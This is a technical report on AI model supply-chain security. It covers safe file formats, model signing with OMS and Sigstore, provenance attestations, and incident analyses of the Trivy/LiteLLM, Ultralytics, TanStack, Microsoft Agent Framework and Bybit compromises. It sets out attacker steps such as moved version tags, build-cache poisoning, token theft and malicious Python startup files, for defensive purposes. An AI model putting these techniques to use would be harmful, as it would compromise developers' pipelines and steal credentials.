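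Moving to safetensors wouldn't solve this problem. Its files hold only tensors, so the template is usually in a separate text file that the format doesn't protect.

The program that reads a file can also have a flaw. Keras, another framework for neural networks, has a format that developers considered safe and a "safe mode" that restricts what a file can do. In early 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in how Keras found and built a model's components. An attacker could use it to craft a file that ran code during loading, even in safe mode. Hugging Face added detection rules for the flaw, but Digregorio and colleagues note that other scanners on the hub still failed to detect such files weeks later. An organisation therefore has to keep its loading software up to date, even if it accepts only safe formats.

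Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reviewed the safetensors software and warned that loose rules for the JSON header could lead two programs to read the same file differently, so a scanner might approve one set of tensors while the server loads another. It also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run hostile code, because it has to open the PyTorch file first.

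### The import check

An organisation can combine these defences in a check that every external model must pass before it enters the internal registry. The check should run on a machine outside the administration system, and approved files then go through the exchange gateway.

1. Check the format. The pipeline downloads one fixed version of the repository and compares every file with a list of allowed types, going by its contents because an attacker can choose any file name. It accepts safetensors weights and ordinary text settings, and rejects scripts and any configuration that points to outside code. It also confirms that the size is plausible and that nothing follows the last tensor. A pickle file may continue only if the organisation needs the model and no safer version exists.

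2. Scan the files. Two scanners that work differently are better than one, and the pipeline should stop if either raises an alarm, crashes or runs out of time. A person then decides what to do. For pickle files, the organisation can add a trial run on an isolated machine, as ModelShield does. The trial should include a few queries, because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found did nothing until someone used them. Engineers should also read the chat template, which is usually short.

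3. Convert in isolation. Opening a pickle file to convert it can set off the attack, so the conversion should take place on a disposable machine with no network connection, passwords or access tokens. PyTorch's restricted mode should stay on. The pipeline keeps only the new safetensors file and destroys the machine. If hostile code does run during the conversion, it can also alter the weights in the new file, so the organisation should discard the result if anything suspicious happens. GGUF files can go through a similar step, since Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can write a clean copy that keeps the original weights.

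4. Record the hashes. The pipeline hashes every file it will deploy, including the tokenizer, configuration and chat template, and notes the source and version of the original. It stores this record where the import machine can't change it later, ideally with a signature. The GPU servers then load only files that match. When the publisher releases an update, even one that changes only the template, the organisation treats it as a new model and starts again from the first step.

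## Signing models before they are deployed

A digital signature reveals any later change to the hashes recorded at import. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed a common format for signing whole models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format on 25 June.

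### Signing a list of files

A model is usually a folder of files, and OMS signs a list of those files. This avoids two problems described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another without invalidating any signature. If the publisher signs the folder as a single block, a user who needs only part of it has to download and check everything.

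1. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder. It can hash several files at once.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them (such as a certificate) in one small file next to the model. The model's own files stay unchanged, so the method works with any file format.

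To verify the model, a server checks that the manifest has a valid signature from a trusted signer. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

Suppose a company signs a model that consists of three files, and an attacker with write access to the registry then changes the chat template. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the GPU server | Match |
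| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| model.safetensors | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | b40a… | b40a… | Yes |
| chat_template.jinja | 29f3… | e85d… | No |

The signature is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but the third hash doesn't match, so the server rejects the model. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the signature check fails.

The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key, which produces a valid signature from the wrong person, or delete the signature file. The server will catch the first attack only if its verification policy lists the accepted signers, and the second only if the policy rejects unsigned models.

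If the company had signed only the weights, the altered template would have passed verification. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how organisations commonly sign only the weights or the container image, and people edit templates and metadata afterwards. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the paper's attack, but open model hubs rarely do this. System prompts need signatures too. A company could give each prompt its own small manifest, so that it can change a prompt without signing the whole model again.

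### When to sign and verify

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after creating it, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts*, approved on 29 September 2025, also advises users to verify the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

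In the earlier example of the 140 GB model, the training team would sign the files at export, and the release server and the GPU servers would verify the signature when they hash the files. For a model from a public hub, the import machine checks the publisher's signature, if there is one, and the company then adds its own.

The signature check at loading is easy to leave out. Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, which manages them across a group of servers and can verify the signature on a container image before starting it. However, the model is often not in the image. In KServe, a model-serving platform built on Kubernetes, a helper program usually downloads the model after Kubernetes has made its checks, so those checks can't cover the model's contents.

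In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposed verifying models in the helper program itself. This design was still under review in July 2026, and operators had to set up such checks by hand. Speed is a poor reason to skip them, since hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for hashing it afterwards. In the 140 GB example, hashing during the download would save most of the 4 minutes 40 seconds that each GPU server spends on a separate pass.

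A company can also package the model as a container image, so that Kubernetes can check it before starting anything. Each server then keeps a copy. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB of files, starting another instance from this copy took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes for a new download. The first delivery could take twice as long as an ordinary download, so the time savings come from repeated starts.

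Files can still change between the check and their use. If the serving program crashes and restarts, KServe doesn't run the helper again, so the program reloads the files without a new check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) closes most of this gap by hashing the weights on the GPU as they load. Hashing GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. The GPU method was up to 269 times faster than a CPU-based one. A company that uses Sentry still has to check the template and configuration files separately.

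### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

Traditionally, a team creates a key pair, keeps the private key for years and distributes the public key or a certificate. Anyone who copies the private key can sign models in the team's name until every user stops accepting signatures made with it.

Sigstore is a set of open-source tools and public services that replaces the long-lived key with a login. Google recommends it as the default for signing models because most developers don't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. It works as follows:

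1. An engineer or an automated job proves its identity through a login provider, such as GitHub.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity and expires within minutes.
3. The tool signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the private key.
4. A user later checks that the certificate names the expected identity, that the signature is valid and that the log dates it to the certificate's short lifetime.

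| | Long-lived private key | Sigstore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signer protects | The private key and its backups, for years | The login account or automated job, and the machine during signing |
| The user protects | The correct public key or certificate | The list of accepted identities and login providers, and Sigstore's root keys |
| Outsiders protect | The certificate authority, if there is one | The login provider, Fulcio and Rekor |
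| After a theft, the attacker can sign | Until users reject the key | Until the owner recovers the account |
| Trace of a false signature | Often none | An entry in the public log |

An attacker who has taken over the signer's account can sign two versions of a model, log both, and give them to different users under one name. Google's claim that the log makes this impossible is therefore too strong. The owner can use the log to discover the false version, but only if someone regularly checks it for signatures the owner didn't make.

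The public log also shows who signed something and when, which a company may not want for an unreleased model, so OMS also works with private Sigstore installations. A private installation suits an administration system without internet access too, but it is one more service to secure. A small company may find it simpler to keep a traditional key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key.

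GPU servers can verify a Sigstore signature without internet access. The signature file includes proof of the log entry, so a server needs only this file, the model and current copies of Sigstore's root keys.

### How many models are signed

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, which is later than CoSAI's ideal, so the signature can't reveal changes made between training and signing. Users download the certificate for checking signatures from NVIDIA's own server. An attacker who controlled both the server and the catalogue could replace the certificate along with a model. A company should therefore verify the certificate once through a separate channel, then keep its own copy.

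In 2025, HiddenLayer reported that Google was working on a prototype. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing:

- Level 1 links a model's contents to the identity of its creator.
- Level 2 also links the model to what it was built from, such as an earlier model.
- Level 3 adds structured claims about training, properties and compliance, which software can check against a policy.

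NVIDIA's signatures, as the company describes them, provide level 1.

Nobody appears to have published a recent count of signed public models. The nearest figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Signing a commit, which is a recorded change to a repository, identifies who made the change but is different from signing a finished model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's verification label.

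Both studies predate OMS, and the share of signed models may have grown since. But a company that imports public models should still expect most of them to arrive unsigned. Its own signature at import protects the files from then on, but does not show what happened to them earlier.

### Quantized copies

Even when a developer signs a model, users often run a quantized copy made by someone else. The copy contains different bytes, so the original signature doesn't apply. The person who made the copy can sign it, but this only identifies the signer and doesn't show that the copy is accurate or free of backdoors.

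A user could check whether a quantized file came from the original model by quantizing the original again and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether published information makes this possible. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Up to 148 (75%) gave access to the original weights and any calibration data. None recorded the build environment of the quantization software, such as the compiler settings and processor type. GGUF has no field for this, so the omission reflects the format as much as the publishers' habits.

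These details matter because different builds of the software can round differently. Some multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once, while others round after each operation. The tiny difference can change the scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes, so two honest people can start with the same model and get different files.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, but the published descriptions were enough for only one. After they added the exact number format of each tensor and used a build that rounds after every operation, seven of the eight matched on standard x86 processors. Using this setting everywhere would make comparison much easier, and in their test it worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%.

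A valid signature shows that a copy is faithful to the original, but the original may itself be malicious. An attacker can also design weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. A company that quantizes its own models should therefore test the quantized version and sign it for release.

### Provenance records and AI bills of materials

The company can also record how it made the quantized version. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines for securing software supply chains that organisations can adopt in stages, includes a format for such provenance records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record covers who or what built the software, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the dependencies.

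The record for the quantized model would list the CI/CD runner, the version of the quantization script, the precision (four bits per weight), and the hashes of the original weights and the new file. The runner signs this record, making it an attestation, which is a signed claim about an artefact. A release server can then check that the training team signed the original weights and that an approved runner made the new file from them.

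SLSA was designed for ordinary software, so an AI team has to add information about training data and how one model was derived from another. The attestation is also only as reliable as the build system, since a compromised pipeline can issue valid attestations for malicious files.

An AI bill of materials is broader and lists a system's components and their relationships. If a serious flaw in a serving library becomes public, a company can search its bills of materials for that library instead of asking every team whether they use it. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches as a main benefit.

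The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum contents for such inventories in May 2026. They fall into seven groups:

| Group | Examples of contents |
| --- | --- |
| Metadata | Author, date and signature of the inventory |
| System | Components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | Producer, version, hash and training methods |
| Datasets | Origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | Libraries, firmware and hardware |
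| Security | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Robustness, uptime and response time |

The working group states that an inventory alone is not enough to secure a supply chain. Organisations have to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. Someone other than the model's producer may write the inventory. If they do not have access to the model file, they should enter its hash as unknown, but then nobody can use the inventory to confirm which file it describes.

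The list has no separate element for chat templates or system prompts, so a company has to add them. The group also considered including an AI system's level of autonomy but decided against a separate element. A company that lets agents release software would still benefit from recording their level of autonomy.

### A gate that checks the claims

Signatures and attestations affect deployment only if something checks them and can stop a release. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every artefact must pass before it enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans for malicious code. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor running programs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the reasons.

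In one example, a team downloads a model that doesn't identify its signer and is stored in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can convert the file or obtain a signature. If the organisation also loads the model in isolation and sees it contact an unknown server, the gate blocks it.

The position paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no test results. The researchers intend to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They would measure how much delay the gate causes, how often it flags harmless artefacts and whether its quarantine records help people decide what to do.

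One planned measure is the share of attack steps at which at least one rule raises an alarm. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so this measure is of little use without the number of false alarms. Because so few public models are signed, a strict gate could quarantine nearly all of them and overwhelm its reviewers. A company could begin by requiring signatures only on its own models, since it controls both their signing and checking. For public models, it could rely on the import check and quarantine only those whose scans fail or are incomplete.

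### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signed files haven't changed since someone using a particular key or identity signed them. It is therefore a strong defence against an attacker who replaces a model in the registry or in transit. It doesn't prove that the model is harmless, since a model backdoored before signing also passes verification. Google's stated guarantee applies only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

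A signature does not prove that the named signer made it willingly or knew about it. An attacker with a stolen key or login can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. CoSAI advises users to reduce their trust in anyone who makes a false claim, but this helps only after someone discovers that the claim is false.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current. Suppose a company withdraws version 4 because its safety filter is faulty. An attacker could put version 4 back in the registry, and its signature would still be valid. The GPU servers therefore need a list of the versions they may load, each identified by the hash of its manifest. The list can include the previous good version for rollbacks.

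### Who holds the keys and the policy

The signing keys and the verification policy belong in the administration system. The policy sets out which signers the servers accept for each model, which versions they may load and which file formats they refuse. An attacker who can edit the policy can add their own public key to the list of accepted signers, which has the same effect as stealing a signing key.

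A company can use two signatures for each model. The training team's signature shows that the files came from the training environment, and a release signature shows that the company approved them for production. If the GPU servers accept only the release signature, an attacker who controls the training environment can't send a model straight to them. The two signing keys should be in different trust zones.

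The release key should never be on a CI/CD runner, which handles code from many sources. The runner can instead send the model's manifest to a signing server in the administration system, which signs it with a key held in a hardware security module. This protects the key from copying, but a compromised runner could still submit a malicious model's manifest for signing. The server should therefore sign a manifest only if its hash matches that of a release someone has approved from an administration workstation.

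Engineers distribute the policy from the administration system to the GPU servers, and the serving software's account doesn't have permission to change it. If a server can't read the policy or complete the check, it should refuse to load the model. An attacker who gains full control of a GPU server can still switch off the check there, but can't make the other servers accept a different model without the release key.

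### Replacing a signature scheme

Signing protects models only if the cryptography behind the signatures is secure. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They named no algorithms, so a company can't tell from the announcement whether its model signatures are affected. Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027 and to finish critical systems earlier.

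An attacker who completely broke the signature scheme could forge a release signature without using the hardware security module. The list of approved manifest hashes would then be the main defence, provided that the hash function was still secure and the list reached the servers by a route that didn't rely on the broken scheme.

A company can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to list where they depend on digital signatures and other cryptography, and to make sure they can replace algorithms. In a deployment pipeline, that list would include the signatures on models, container images, provenance records and software updates. If the company uses Sigstore, the list would also include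 the signatures made by the login provider, Fulcio and Rekor, which the company can't replace itself.

While the company moves to a new signature scheme, the GPU servers should be able to accept both the old and the new one, and then reject the old one from a fixed date. Before that date, the company has to re-sign every model it wants to keep. It should do this while the old signatures are still trustworthy, because once someone breaks the old scheme, the company can't use them to tell a genuine model from a forged one. Hashing and signing a 140 GB model again takes minutes, so the main work is finding and updating every program that checks signatures.

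A company may have to change signature schemes more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production systems were affected, but a team that hard-codes its new scheme into the serving code could have to repeat the migration. It would be better to make the scheme a setting in the verification policy and to rehearse a change on one GPU server.

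## A poisoned AI library and its build pipeline

A signed model still runs on software written mostly by people other than its developer, and an attacker who alters one library in that software can get into production without touching the model. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs send requests to AI models from many providers in one common format. Companies build it into their programs or run it as a gateway, a server that holds the keys to their accounts with the model providers and forwards requests. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build pipeline.

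### From the scanner to the library

The attack began in the pipeline of Trivy, a scanner maintained by Aqua Security. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated GitHub jobs in late February and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. In *20 Days Later* (2026), Boost Security considers it highly likely that they used the same stolen token on 19 March.

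That day the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made component for running the scanner in a GitHub pipeline. A tag is a label for one recorded state of the code, but anyone with sufficient rights can move it to another. Pipelines that had requested the same version for years now received malicious code. The attackers copied the author, date and message of each original commit, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. Their malware ran before the real scan, which then produced the results users expected.

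Aqua contained the attack about three hours later, but pipelines could still fetch the poisoned trivy-action until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions as container images.

At some point LiteLLM's pipeline ran a poisoned copy of the scanner Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the project's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three causes. The pipeline downloaded Trivy without fixing a version, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries in that environment, where the scanner could read them. LiteLLM used the build service CircleCI, so the poisoned copy probably did not arrive through the moved GitHub tags. Boost Security found that it had also spread through the software installer Homebrew and Amazon's container registry.

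The attackers then uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They didn't change the source code on GitHub or use the official release process, so a reviewer reading the public code would have found nothing wrong.

### What the two versions did

| | Version 1.82.7 | Version 1.82.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published on 24 March (UTC) | 10:39 | 10:52 |
| Where the malware was | In the gateway's code | In the gateway's code and in a Python startup file |
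| When it ran | When a program loaded the gateway | Whenever Python started, including during installation |

The startup file made the second version much more dangerous. Python runs certain instructions in such files every time it starts, whether or not a program uses the library they came with. A CI/CD job that only installed 1.82.8 could therefore have its secrets stolen.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote servers), cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes access tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it found a Kubernetes token, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a backdoor on each machine. On a cluster of GPU servers, an attacker with that access could replace the model or switch off the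 signature check.

The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed an engineer's computer. Without the crash, the theft could easily have gone on for days. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin in the engineer's code editor downloaded LiteLLM as a dependency. The startup file launched a second Python process, which ran the startup file again, and the processes multiplied until the computer crashed. The engineer investigated, and FutureSearch, whose AI research product uses LiteLLM, reported the package to PyPI. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and someone using the owner's account closed the discussion.

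Sources disagree on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads in that time, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. PyPI says the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than FutureSearch's 46 minutes. A company checking its logs should use an even longer window than PyPI's, because LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

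There were fewer victims than downloads, since one build server can download a package many times a day. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

Many victims installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it directly, of which 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed a poisoned version. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its developers had pinned the version of every library in it.

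### Why a poisoned package can have valid provenance

The March attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so nothing linked their packages to the project's source code. In December 2024, attackers had instead used the build pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, and their first packages carried genuine provenance records.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers targeted the build cache, where automated jobs keep files to save time on later runs. The release job took malicious code from the cache, built it into the library and published the result as usual. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the code installed a cryptocurrency miner. The first poisoned version stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*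 (2024).

Three days after the first release, the attackers published two more versions with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. These had no provenance records, so investigators could see at once that they hadn't come through the normal pipeline. The first two versions did have records, so investigators knew to look for the malicious code in the repository or the build, but people installing the library got no warning from those records.

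A larger attack in May 2026 used the same weakness against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance guidelines, reconstructed the steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured job ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had accepted it.
2. That code put malicious files in the build cache.
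3. The genuine release job later restored the cache and ran the attacker's code.
4. The code read the job's short-lived identity token from the runner's memory. With it, the attacker published the packages and obtained valid Sigstore signatures.

The provenance records correctly identified the repository, workflow and build service, but the build service could not detect that hostile code had entered the process. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry on the flaw, the attacker published 84 malicious versions in about six minutes.

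Some reports credited these packages with SLSA's build level 3. SLSA replied that the build service met only level 2, which requires a hosted service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to stop one build from tampering with another's cache and keep signing credentials out of the build's reach. SLSA was defending its own guidelines, but its argument is sound, because the attacker's code reached the release job only through the shared cache. A simpler warning sign was that new packages appeared even though both release jobs had failed. An alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes.

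LiteLLM was compromised a second time, by a new method, on 21 October 2026, after the project had rebuilt its pipeline. The attackers used GitHub tokens stolen from three of its engineers, one to change the pipeline and start a release, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The pipeline then built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, from a lookalike repository, as Neely (2026) recounts in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*. Build records for the container image named the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real project, BerriAI/litellm.

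A company that accepted only images built from the repository with the exact expected name could have rejected this one automatically. The same rule would have let the TanStack packages through, because they were built from the real TanStack repository. Checking the source is still worthwhile, but a company can't rely on it to detect hostile code inside a genuine build.

LiteLLM believes the attackers found the tokens in the logs of its internal gateway, which was exposed to the internet. Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that passed through the gateway, and the gateway could log it. A company that runs such a gateway should protect the logs as carefully as its passwords, or stop recording the full text that passes through.

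### Where each control would have broken the chain

The March attack had to succeed at every step in the table to reach a company that used LiteLLM. The last two steps took place in that company's own systems.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers reuse access stolen from Trivy weeks earlier | Aqua | Tokens that expire quickly; complete replacement after a theft |
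| LiteLLM's pipeline downloads the poisoned scanner | LiteLLM | Trivy pinned by hash; an internal mirror with a delay |
| The scanner reads the publishing credentials | LiteLLM | Separate environments for scanning and publishing |
| The scanner sends the credentials to the attackers | LiteLLM | A runner that can reach only approved addresses |
| Attackers upload poisoned packages to PyPI | LiteLLM | Short-lived publishing tokens |
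| A company's build installs the poisoned library | The company | LiteLLM pinned by hash; an internal mirror with a delay |
| The malware steals the company's secrets | The company | Restricted runners; separate development and production chains |

#### Pinning by hash

A pipeline that pins a tool by hash accepts only a file with the contents the team approved. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy this way, its pipeline would have kept running the copy it already had, whatever the attackers published. Pinning by version name is weaker because a tag can be moved to different code, as the attackers did with trivy-action.

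Version numbers on PyPI had a similar weakness, because someone with a project's publishing credentials could add a new file to an old release. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI announcement quoted by Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

The pins also have to cover indirect dependencies, since the FutureSearch engineer had never asked for LiteLLM. A lock file does this by listing every library a program needs, with its version and hash. A team still has to update the list, and if it accepts every new hash without review, it will eventually approve a poisoned release.

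#### A mirror with a delay

An internal mirror is a company's own store of packages, which its runners use instead of the public index. PyPI gives three days as an example of a waiting period for new releases. That wait would have kept out the first poisoned Ultralytics version and the poisoned LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. It would also have protected LiteLLM from the compromised Trivy scanner, because Trivy 0.69.4 disappeared within hours and the malicious images of 22 March were only two days old when the attackers published the poisoned LiteLLM.

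The mirror should count the three days from when it first receives a file. If it relied on the date recorded in the code, the backdated Trivy commits would have looked several years old.

Even if everyone waits to install new releases, security companies can find some malware by scanning them. In October, several companies spotted the poisoned LiteLLM release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half. Waiting gives the index time to act on such warnings, but does not protect against malware that stays dormant for a week.

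Two companies' experience supports delaying the adoption of new releases. Aqua adds new open-source versions of Trivy to its commercial product only after a delay and a security review, and the product never included the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware reached two employees' devices in May while the company was still introducing a minimum age for packages. Those devices didn't yet have the setting, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

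OpenAI had decided to speed up these controls after an earlier incident. On 31 March, a job that signed its Mac applications downloaded a poisoned version of Axios, a JavaScript library. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident to a movable tag and the lack of a minimum package age. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the signing certificate, partly because of when the certificate entered the job, but the company replaced the certificate anyway. If the certificate's key had been on a separate signing server, its safety wouldn't have depended on timing.

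#### Short-lived publishing tokens

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature replaces a stored credential with a short-lived token, which PyPI issues after checking the identity of the build job. If LiteLLM had used this in March, and only the publishing job could request a token, the scanner would have found no PyPI credential to steal. LiteLLM adopted the feature after the attack.

Short-lived tokens don't protect a release job in which hostile code is already running. The TanStack attacker stole the temporary token during the release job and used it immediately. The attackers who targeted LiteLLM in October had the release pipeline publish for them.

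On 17 November 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the malware copied stored credentials, including those for Hugging Face, and then requested new ones from cloud services. Nobody has confirmed that any service issued them. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argued that a build system able to request access tokens "is itself a credential". If such a system is compromised, the company has to replace stolen passwords, review what the system may request, and cancel any tokens already issued to it.

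PyPI quarantined the first of these versions after 31 minutes, but two minutes later the attackers uploaded the second, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). A company that had blocked only the first version number could still have installed the second, whereas a delayed mirror would have kept out both.

#### Runners without open internet access

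A runner that gets its packages from an internal mirror needs to reach very few outside addresses. The Trivy malware sent the data it stole to a misspelt version of Aqua's web address, which an allow-list would have blocked.

However, if the first attempt failed and the malware had found a suitable GitHub token, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the stolen data there. Many pipelines need access to GitHub, so an allow-list would let this through. The company also needs to give its runners tokens that can't create repositories, or keep its code on an internal server. Even a runner with no outside connection can build malicious code into a release, because the malware doesn't need the internet to alter a file.

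#### Separate chains

In LiteLLM's pipeline, a scanner and a publishing job shared the same secrets. ANSSI's advice to separate development CI/CD from production CI/CD applies to this fault. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. Under this plan, a poisoned scanner could still falsify its report, but it would not have access to the publishing credentials.

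In a company that uses LiteLLM, separate chains keep the production keys away from a poisoned copy on a development runner. But if the production chain installs the same version an hour later, the malware gets those keys too. The production chain should therefore use only packages that have already been in the mirror for the full waiting period.

### Where a dedicated workstation would have made no difference

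The attackers stole the Trivy token from GitHub's automated jobs and LiteLLM's publishing credentials from a CircleCI runner. They could then upload packages to PyPI from any computer. The attack would have gone the same way even if every LiteLLM engineer had worked on a locked-down administration workstation in March. A company that secures its workstations but lets its runners download the latest version of everything remains exposed to this kind of theft.

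Dedicated workstations matter more for the people who install a poisoned library. FutureSearch's engineer was using an ordinary development machine, where editor plugins fetch new packages automatically. The malware could have reached any production credentials on such a machine, whereas an administration workstation would not have had the plugin. In OpenAI's May incident, the malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could open. Some of those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications, so the company had to replace the certificates.

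Dedicated workstations could also have helped in October if LiteLLM had made the release pipeline accept changes and approvals only from them. The attackers could not then have used the stolen tokens on their own computers and would have had to take over an engineer's workstation first.

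## A hijacked developer workstation and the Bybit theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit is a better test of ANSSI's argument for dedicated workstations than the March attack on LiteLLM, because the LiteLLM attack didn't depend on an engineer's computer. According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), a North Korean group stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange on 21 February 2025. The attack began on a developer's laptop at another company.

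That company runs Safe{Wallet}, a service for approving cryptocurrency transfers. Bybit kept a large reserve in a wallet that released money only after three authorised people had signed the transfer, which they did on Safe{Wallet}'s website. Each signer's browser downloaded the site's JavaScript code from storage that Safe{Wallet} rented from AWS. Anyone who could overwrite those files could change what the signers saw and what they signed.

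### From the laptop to the production website

Safe{Wallet} investigated the theft with the security company Mandiant. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes their finding that the laptop's owner, "Developer1", was one of very few staff with elevated access. On 4 February, Developer1 downloaded a project that looked like a stock-investment simulator but contained malware.

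| Date in 2025 (UTC) | What the attackers did | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February | Registered the web address that the malware would contact | |
| 4 February | Infected Developer1's Mac | 2 days |
| 5 February | Entered Safe{Wallet}'s AWS environment and began exploring it | 1 day |
| 19 February, 15:29:25 | Replaced a JavaScript file on the production website | 14 days |
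| 21 February, 14:13:35 | Took over Bybit's wallet during a routine transfer | 46 hours 44 minutes |
| 21 February, about 14:15 | Put clean files back | 1 or 2 minutes |

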